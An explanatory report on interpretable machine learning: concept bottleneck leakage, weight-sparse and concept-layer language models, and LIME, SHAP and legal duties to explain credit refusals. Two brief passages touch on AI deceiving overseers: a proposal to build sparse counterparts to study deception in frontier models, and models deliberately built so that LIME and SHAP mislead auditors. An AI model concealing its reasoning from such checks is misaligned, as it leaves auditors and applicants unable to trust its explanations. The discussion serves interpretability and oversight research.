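Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict that the person is male. The paper tests for leakage by comparing how well simple classifiers can predict the answer from the model's concept scores and from the true concept values. If the model's scores predict it much better, that indicates leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly, but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

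A model can also get a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs that represent concepts in a richer form scored about 0.1. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, but they are a good reason to combine a leakage measure with a test of whether the answer depends on the concepts at all.

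Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to propose and label them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that the generated lists are incomplete too. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a trained network. The autoencoder breaks the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined 65,536 such features from an image network. Only about 19% scored above average both for matching a recognizable concept and for steering another model's output towards it. The features also missed 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists related to ImageNet, the image collection used to train the autoencoder.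 Kulkarni and colleagues therefore replaced the least useful features with a layer of concepts that the user names.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. For the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, adding one concept typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The text therefore influences the answer, but the result is weak evidence of how well people could correct the model, because choosing the concept required knowing the correct class.

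### Corrections by real people

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models in two studies with a total of 705 people, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, participants sorted photographs of Savannah and Le Conte's sparrows, either alone or with help from a classifier that was right on 80% of them. People working alone were 73% accurate. Accuracy was 79% for those who saw only the classifier's answer, 82% for those who also saw its six concepts, and 83% for those who could also correct the concepts. Both groups that saw concepts did reliably better than people working alone, but their lead over the answer-only group could be chance.

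About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. The others were 86% accurate, reliably better than people who saw only the classifier's answer, though they may have been more motivated. In the other study, participants looked for fraudulent emails using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", and making corrections didn't improve their accuracy. Seeing the concepts did help them resist the classifier's mistakes. On emails it misjudged, those who could see but not change the concepts were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

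The sparrow study was a favorable test because it used only six concepts, all clearly visible in every photograph. Even so, participants changed only 33% of the concepts the classifier had wrong. They also changed 5% of those it had right. The simulated expert in Koh and colleagues' experiments fixed every wrong concept it was asked about.

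## Language models built to be readable inside

Six concepts were enough to tell two kinds of sparrow apart, but no short list covers everything a language model may have to write about, from sparrows to tax law. OpenAI tried to get around this problem in 2025 by thinning out a model's connections until a person could trace them, and found this extremely expensive. In 2026, the company Guide Labs kept an ordinary transformer and expressed its last step in terms of tens of thousands of named concepts. It reports that this costs little.

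### Setting most weights to zero

An ordinary language model is dense, meaning nearly all its weights are nonzero, so each neuron (a small unit that computes one number) connects to a great many others. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

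Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and limited how many weights could be nonzero. After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and lowers the limit over the first half of training. A removed connection can return, because the algorithm still computes an update for every weight, and a large enough update puts the weight back among the largest. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

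When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training tends to put each concept in one neuron or a few.

### Cutting out a circuit

The OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to measure how readable the result was. Each gives the model the beginning of some Python code and two possible next tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the correct quotation mark, single or double. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

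For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of the model's neurons and other small units that can still do the task with a target average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The algorithm removes a unit by freezing it at its average value over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input. The remaining units and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, form the circuit for that task.

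Freezing everything except a task's circuit shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the full model might still reach the same answer by another route. The researchers therefore also froze each circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks fell sharply, so the circuits were also necessary.

Sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss are equally good at predicting Python code in general. In a comparison of such models, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

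### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit they describe has 12 units and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello` and the model has to close the quotation. It does so in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it signals that a quotation starts here. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
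2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark. It then copies the second signal to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A programmer could write the same procedure in a few lines. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Some units have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to something else.

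A second circuit, which decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, shows how such a reading can help an overseer. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The obvious flaw is that additional tokens can dilute the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

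Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and the full, unpruned model did. They also made it add an extra bracket by putting an unmatched one in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, so studying the readable model revealed a fault in models whose internals nobody had interpreted.

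These successes come from three circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units, though much less than in dense models.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

Freezing a unit at its average is a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's value with values that unit takes on other inputs, and it requires any two values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced their main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't match what the full model computes.

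The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model. Passing the pruning tests is weaker evidence for the others, since a circuit can be small and give the right answers on a narrow task while the full model does something more complicated.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time instead of pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model affects the model's predictions almost only at the words "import" and "from".

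They tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In OpenAI's model, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled reliably passed. The fairest comparison is between two models that Drori had trained with the same design on the same simple stories. The rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. A fourth model, also dense, scored 0.4%.

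So sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and this finding doesn't depend on the disputed circuits. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a role that these rules can't express, since the rules are short programs that mostly check a token and its neighbors.

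### The price of sparse weights

OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues argue that even on chips designed for them, sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones.

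Legibility also reduces capability when the model's size is fixed, because setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both legibility and capability, because training has more places to put each connection. The researchers have not managed to extend this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number for a language model.

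Sparse and dense models tend to do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models that differ only in their random starting point, so sparsity seems to have little effect on which tokens a model predicts poorly. The extra computing power that sparse models need therefore mostly changes how they compute their predictions. The comparison only measures how badly the models do on each token, so they could still make different mistakes on the hard ones.

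*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, a compromise that takes less compute. Its weights stay dense, but it restricts what passes between some parts of the model. Before each block of neurons, a bottleneck reduces the incoming signal to a small number of active features chosen from a very large set, and the neurons receive only those features. A formula generates the features' directions when needed, which avoids storing and loading a huge table in every layer.

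The larger model has 1.3 billion parameters. It needed 20 billion tokens of training to match a dense model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long to process, so training took about 8 times as long. The researchers' overall estimate for a model this size is 8 to 14 times. In three tests, changing the model's answer required editing fewer features than with a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model. However, the features have no names, and they scored worse than the autoencoder's on an automated test of how well a language model could describe them. The attention heads are also as hard to read as those in an ordinary model.

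### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs builds readable models, so it has an interest in showing that readability has few drawbacks. Its language model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. The model is trained to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens rather than strictly one token after another.

Madsen and colleagues first had to build a list of concepts. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags, and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones of voice. They then trained another model to label the whole training set with these concepts.

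Nine annotators tested whether the concepts made sense to people by trying to name each one from a list of its typical words. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% they judged that the words didn't. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people scored 3.50. The machine-written names are therefore about as good as people's own, but some of the concepts are vague.

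The concept layer sits at the very end of the model. By then the transformer has turned the text into a list of numbers, h, from which an ordinary model would compute a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the contributions from named concepts, and u is the sum from about 100,000 further concepts that the model developed during training and that have no names. The remainder, ε, is whatever is left. The final step only multiplies and adds, so a token's score splits into the same three parts exactly:

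score(token) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

where w is the token's own list of weights. At each position, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is writing a football report and gives the word "goal" a score of 6.3. Named concepts such as "football" supply 2.0 of that, unnamed concepts 3.5 and the remainder 0.8. A reader can see exactly how much "football" raised the score, but not why the model gave the concept "football" the score it did, because the whole transformer lies between the text and the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

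### How much passes through the names

The company measures what share of each score comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. The average share was 87.6% after the main training and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. The remainder contributed the rest, about 12% and 11% respectively.

Those figures overstate how readable the model is, because they count named and unnamed concepts together. In the football example, concepts supply 5.5 of the 6.3 points, or 87%. That share would be the same if named concepts supplied only 0.1 points and unnamed ones 5.4, but a reader would then learn almost nothing. The 12% is therefore the minimum a reader misses, and the true figure could be much higher.

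Removing the remainder would force everything through the two sets of concepts and raise the measured share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, but the model lost enough capability that they kept the remainder. To reduce the model's reliance on it, they randomly switched off parts of it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

When the model is running, the three parts always add up to h, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The final step therefore receives all the information in h, which probably helps explain why the layer reduces performance so little. A strict concept bottleneck would lose any information its concepts could not express. Named concepts can also leak extra information, as they did in the image classifiers. The company limits this early in training by often replacing the model's concept scores with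 the correct labels, but it phases out the replacement before training ends.

The concepts give users some control. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal numbers should make it write about that concept, but in a first test this never worked for about a third of the concepts, however strongly the direction was applied. After some training aimed at this weakness, a language model acting as judge gave the steered text 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before that training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59, so prompting expressed the concept more weakly but produced much better text.

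### The scaling experiments

To find out whether the cost grows with size, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, one that writes token by token and one like Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept layer. For every kind they set four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each, then fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget:

lowest loss = a × C^α

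where C is the computing power and α determines how fast the loss falls. For models that write token by token, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. Ten times more computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the other kind, α went from −0.053 to −0.072. The company concludes that the concept layer shifts these rates by a small, fixed amount instead of imposing a penalty that grows with scale.

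The curves probably overstate how much models with concepts improve with size. They imply that the penalty shrinks and that these models eventually do better than models without concepts, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues point to a likely cause. The concept list is the same length for every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models with concepts unusually inefficient, which steepens the curve.

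Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.25 that the simple curve predicted for a model trained with that much computing power. A more flexible curve, which allows for a floor below which loss can't fall, predicted 2.61. The experiments are good evidence that the performance penalty for making a model readable doesn't grow over the range they cover, but weaker evidence of how large it is in an 8-billion-parameter model, since the matched pairs were all smaller.

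A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in computing power. If α is −0.060, a model whose loss is 5% too high needs about 2.3 times as much computing power to make up the gap. A fixed offset in loss can therefore be expensive for a developer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the average scores in percent, on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

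| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company says the Steerling-8B base model comes within about 10% of the others on average. The six other base models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% below that. It beats the two weakest and trails the strongest by almost 16 points. After instruction training, the gap to the average of the others widens to 26%.

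Neither gap shows how much the concept layer alone reduces performance, because the models also differ in computing power and training. Steerling-8B's main training included little mathematics or code, and its developers had to repair other damage from a training schedule that hid too many tokens.

### Why the two verdicts on cost differ

OpenAI restricts every weight in the model because it wants to follow a computation from the first token to the answer. Guide Labs leaves the transformer as it is and makes only the last step readable. The ParityTransformer falls between them in both how much it makes readable and how much performance it loses, since it restricts what enters each block of neurons but leaves attention alone. The three systems differ in size and training data, so they can't establish a general law, but the pattern is what one would expect if the loss depends on how much of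 the computation a person must be able to read. Guide Labs' own trial without the remainder fits the same pattern.

The two also measure the penalty for legibility differently. OpenAI estimates how much more computing power a sparse model needs to match a dense one. Guide Labs mainly asks whether the penalty changes with scale, but a constant penalty can still be large.

Guide Labs and Leo Gao of OpenAI want legibility for different purposes. Guide Labs hopes to sell people a model they can inspect and adjust. Gao wants clean circuits, and accepts having to train a special model as a drawback of getting them. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the training expense a "terrible cost".

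His team has therefore started to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

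Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart for one important kind of behavior in a frontier model, such as deception, instead of for everything the model does. This would take far less compute than training a sparse frontier model, and the frontier model would keep its abilities because its weights would not change. But its developers would rely on a separate explanation of an opaque model, and they would have to show that the sparse counterpart reaches its answers the same way.

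## Credit decisions that must come with reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons. If the lender uses a table of points, its staff can read the reasons off the table. If it uses boosted trees or a neural network, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which has to be faithful because the law requires the reasons that actually affected the decision. Whether the lender generates the explanation with LIME or SHAP doesn't change the refusal.

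### LIME: a simple model fitted near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It explains a single refusal in three steps:

1. It creates many imaginary applicants who resemble the real one, for example by changing her income or debts.
2. It runs the lender's model on each of them and records the scores.
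3. It fits a simple linear model to those scores, using only a few inputs and counting the closest imaginary applicants most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is an imaginary applicant, f(z) is the lender's score for that applicant, and w(z) is larger the closer z is to the real one. The inputs with the largest weights in g become the explanation.

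The result depends on how close the imaginary incomes are to the applicant's. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0.6 to anyone earning less than $40,000 and 0.3 to everyone else, and the applicant earns $38,000. If the imaginary incomes all lie within $1,000 of hers, every score is 0.6 and income gets a weight of zero. If they are spread evenly over $10,000 on either side and all count equally, the best-fitting line falls by about 0.02 for each extra $1,000. Both results describe the model correctly at their own scale, but only the wider range would lead the lender to put "income" in the letter.

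*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in fitting these simple models. One is that LIME draws its imaginary applicants at random, so two runs on the same refusal can produce different weights.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

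Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.45. For one applicant the score is 0.2 with neither input known, 0.5 with income only, 0.4 with debt only and 0.9 with both, so the lender refuses her. How much each input adds depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
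| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

SHAP credits each input with its average, 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.7.

The two credits don't show that having a low income and high debts at the same time has an effect of its own. Low income alone adds 0.3 and high debts alone add 0.2. The other 0.2 of the 0.7 total comes from having both, and SHAP splits it equally between the two credits.

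With n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any group of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score by adding up credits, only SHAP has three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the credits add up to the score. Missingness means that an absent input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a new model relies more on an input, the credit for that input can't fall. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME doesn't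 guarantee that its weights will account for the whole score.

But the proof takes the scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 as given. Most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what "not known" means. A common choice is to fill the gap with other applicants' values and average the resulting scores. If inputs are related, this creates combinations that are rare among real applicants, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.

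The alternative is to fill the gap only with values from applicants who resemble this one in the known inputs. That avoids strange combinations but can attribute part of the score to an input the model never uses. Suppose a model reads only income, and an applicant's income raises her score from 0.2 to 0.6. She lives in a poor area, and people with her ZIP code score 0.4 on average. If ZIP code comes first, it seems to add 0.2, and if it comes second, it adds nothing. SHAP would attribute 0.1 to ZIP code and 0.3 to income, even though changing the ZIP code would never change the score.

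Exact calculation is also slow, because 20 inputs form about a million groups. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. The general-purpose version of SHAP therefore uses an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Lenders buy opaque models largely because those assumptions are false. A later version, Tree SHAP, does better on models like boosted trees by using the structure of decision trees.

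### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues named the resulting difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they came across disagreeing explanations in their daily work. That figure measures how many interviewees encounter the problem, not how often two methods disagree about a given refusal.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose risk falls by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns exactly the average. LIME treats income as important because changing it would change the score, while SHAP gives it no credit because it didn't move this applicant's score away from the average. A lender could defend either answer as a reason, but the letter is supposed to give the actual reason.

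SHAP's credits can also be a poor guide to what happens when an input changes. In the worked example, if a typical income has the same effect as an unknown one, switching the applicant to a typical income lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, and the lender approves the loan. But income's credit is 0.4, which suggests that the score would fall only to 0.5, still a refusal. SHAP's credits aren't meant to predict the effect of such a change, because they are averages over different orders. But the applicant will probably read the letter as advice about what to change, and for that purpose the explanation is unfaithful.

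Researchers have also deliberately built models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. An auditor who has only the explanations therefore can't be sure what the model is doing.

### The American duty to give reasons

The American rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the act. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

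Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A letter that listed the ZIP code in the example above would break that requirement. The lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

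A lender with a scoring system can choose its reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. These invented figures are for a scorecard with a pass mark of 80:

| Factor | Applicant's points | All applicants | Shortfall | Those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
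| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 34 | 4 |
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 10 | 28 | 8 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 97 | 37 | 82 | 22 |

Payment history is the main reason for the refusal if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, but the least important of the three if the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed. The regulation accepts both methods, so two lenders could send different letters about the same refusal, even with a model that anyone can read.

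On a scorecard like this, the shortfalls are exactly what SHAP would calculate if it filled gaps with values from the same comparison group. Each factor adds the same number of points whatever order the factors are added in, so averaging over orders changes nothing. Legal reasons and post-hoc explanations differ only when the model isn't a simple sum. An opaque model gives no separate points for debt, so there is no average debt score to compare with. The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how a lender would show this for a model to which neither method applies.

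The CFPB had tried to settle how these rules apply to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give accurate, specific reasons. Lenders often copy reasons into their letters from the CFPB's checklist of samples. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) took the position that they could not rely on the checklist if it didn't contain the real reason. The accompanying announcement gave the example of a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of how they spend money. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to name the behavior that counted against the customer.

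The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this didn't change the rules they explained. The agency then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires reasons to describe the factors actually scored. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone therefore faces much the same legal difficulty as before, though with less guidance and perhaps less risk of action by the bureau.

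One of the three changes does affect models. The bureau removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. That test gave lenders a reason to look for a different model, whereas they can meet the duty to explain a refusal by writing a better letter.

Other American rules are still developing. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets objected that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used and let them correct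 mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). A correction could reverse a refusal without changing the model.

### Explanation rights in Europe

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's highest court what the company had to provide.

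The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling of February 27, 2025. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. On this view, a lender can't meet its duty simply by publishing the formula of an interpretable-by-design model, even if an expert could easily understand it.

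The court also suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is safer than a list of credits in one respect, because the company can check it by running the model again. In the worked example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved with a typical income, but not with typical debts alone, because the score would still be 0.5. But such statements cover only the changes the lender chose to test, so they can be true and still omit what the applicant most wants to know. They also don't show how the model treats other people.

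Companies often argue that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision from the organization using the system, such as the bank. Systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New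 application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.

A refused applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2, 2027, though the GDPR right doesn't depend on that date. The Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union published amendments that postponed many of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so formally it already applies. But Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply to credit scoring until the December 2027 date.

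### When the duty changes the model

None of these laws requires a lender to use a readable model. A lender can keep an opaque model, use SHAP to produce the reasons, and change only the letters it sends. The duty to give reasons affects who gets credit only if the lender decides it can't produce or defend those reasons and changes the model.

The most thorough change is to return to a scorecard or another additive model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and invited teams to predict which borrowers would fall behind and to explain the predictions. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model made of readable subscores instead of explaining an opaque one, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. On that dataset, legibility seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. But the inputs were already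 well-prepared summaries of credit history, which favors simple models, and the competition predates the tabular foundation models that now lead the benchmarks.

A smaller change is to force the score to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, a lender might require that if two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more can't have the higher risk score. Without such a rule, a flexible model can learn that people earning slightly more are slightly riskier, and the lender would then have to tell someone that their income was too high. Caruana's rule that the pneumonia model's age curve must never go down is the same kind of constraint.

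A small invented example shows how this changes decisions. A lender has records of 1,000 borrowers in each of four income bands:

| Income band | Borrowers who defaulted | Estimated risk without the rule | Estimated risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Second | 60 | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Third | 70 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Highest | 40 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The rule merges the two middle bands because their risks are in the wrong order. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 6.2%, it accepts the second band without the rule but refuses it with the rule. If the limit is 6.8%, it refuses the third band without the rule but accepts it with the rule. The constrained model always fits the old records a little worse. It may do better on new applicants if the difference between the middle bands was due to chance, or worse if the difference was real.

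A lender can also drop an input. The commentary on Regulation B gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender that doesn't want to send such a letter has an incentive to remove the input, even if it improves predictions. As with asthma in the hospital model, a retrained model may recover part of the same information from other inputs. The letters would then accurately list those other inputs, but wouldn't tell applicants which input they had replaced.

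Giving reasons may also affect a model by changing what applicants do. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* cites legislative history from 1976 in which lawmakers hoped that refused applicants would learn from the reasons. That hope isn't evidence that applicants change their behavior, and a letter that says only "length of residence" tells them little about what to change. If a more specific letter leads someone to pay off debts, their risk score and their actual risk should both fall, but if they move the debts somewhere the lender can't see, only the score falls. If many people did that, debt would become a worse predictor and the lender would have to retrain its model.

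### Putting the explanation into the training

A developer can go further and make an explanation part of what the model is trained to achieve. A method from 2017 known as "right for the right reasons" does this by penalizing a neural network for relying on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant or forbidden. In simplified form, training minimizes

L_Y + λ Σ aⱼ sⱼ²

L_Y is again the task loss. The slope sⱼ measures how sharply the model's output changes when input j changes slightly, and aⱼ is 1 if input j is forbidden and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

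Suppose a credit model uses ZIP code, treated here as a numerical measure of the area, and has a loss of 0.40 and a slope of 0.5 for ZIP code. A second model does not use ZIP code and has a loss of 0.43. With λ at 1, adding the squared slope gives the first model a total of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, while the second model's total remains 0.43. Training therefore selects the second model, even though it predicts slightly worse. Unlike LIME or SHAP, this use of an explanation can change who gets a loan.

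The penalty doesn't have to lower accuracy on new data. In one test of the method, images of handwritten digits had a gray patch in a corner, and its shade indicated the digit in the training images but not in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test images. Penalizing use of the patch pushed the network towards the shape of the handwriting, which still identified the digit. Later methods use the same approach with other measures of an input's influence, or let a person mark wrong reasons during training.

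Training lowers the measurement but doesn't necessarily end the model's reliance on the forbidden input. The earlier model that jumped from 0.6 to 0.3 at an income of $40,000 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a penalty on its slope would be close to zero even though income decides every case. A network could move towards such steps, or use permitted inputs to reconstruct the forbidden one. The developer therefore has to test the finished model by changing the forbidden input by large amounts and by checking whether the other inputs can predict it.

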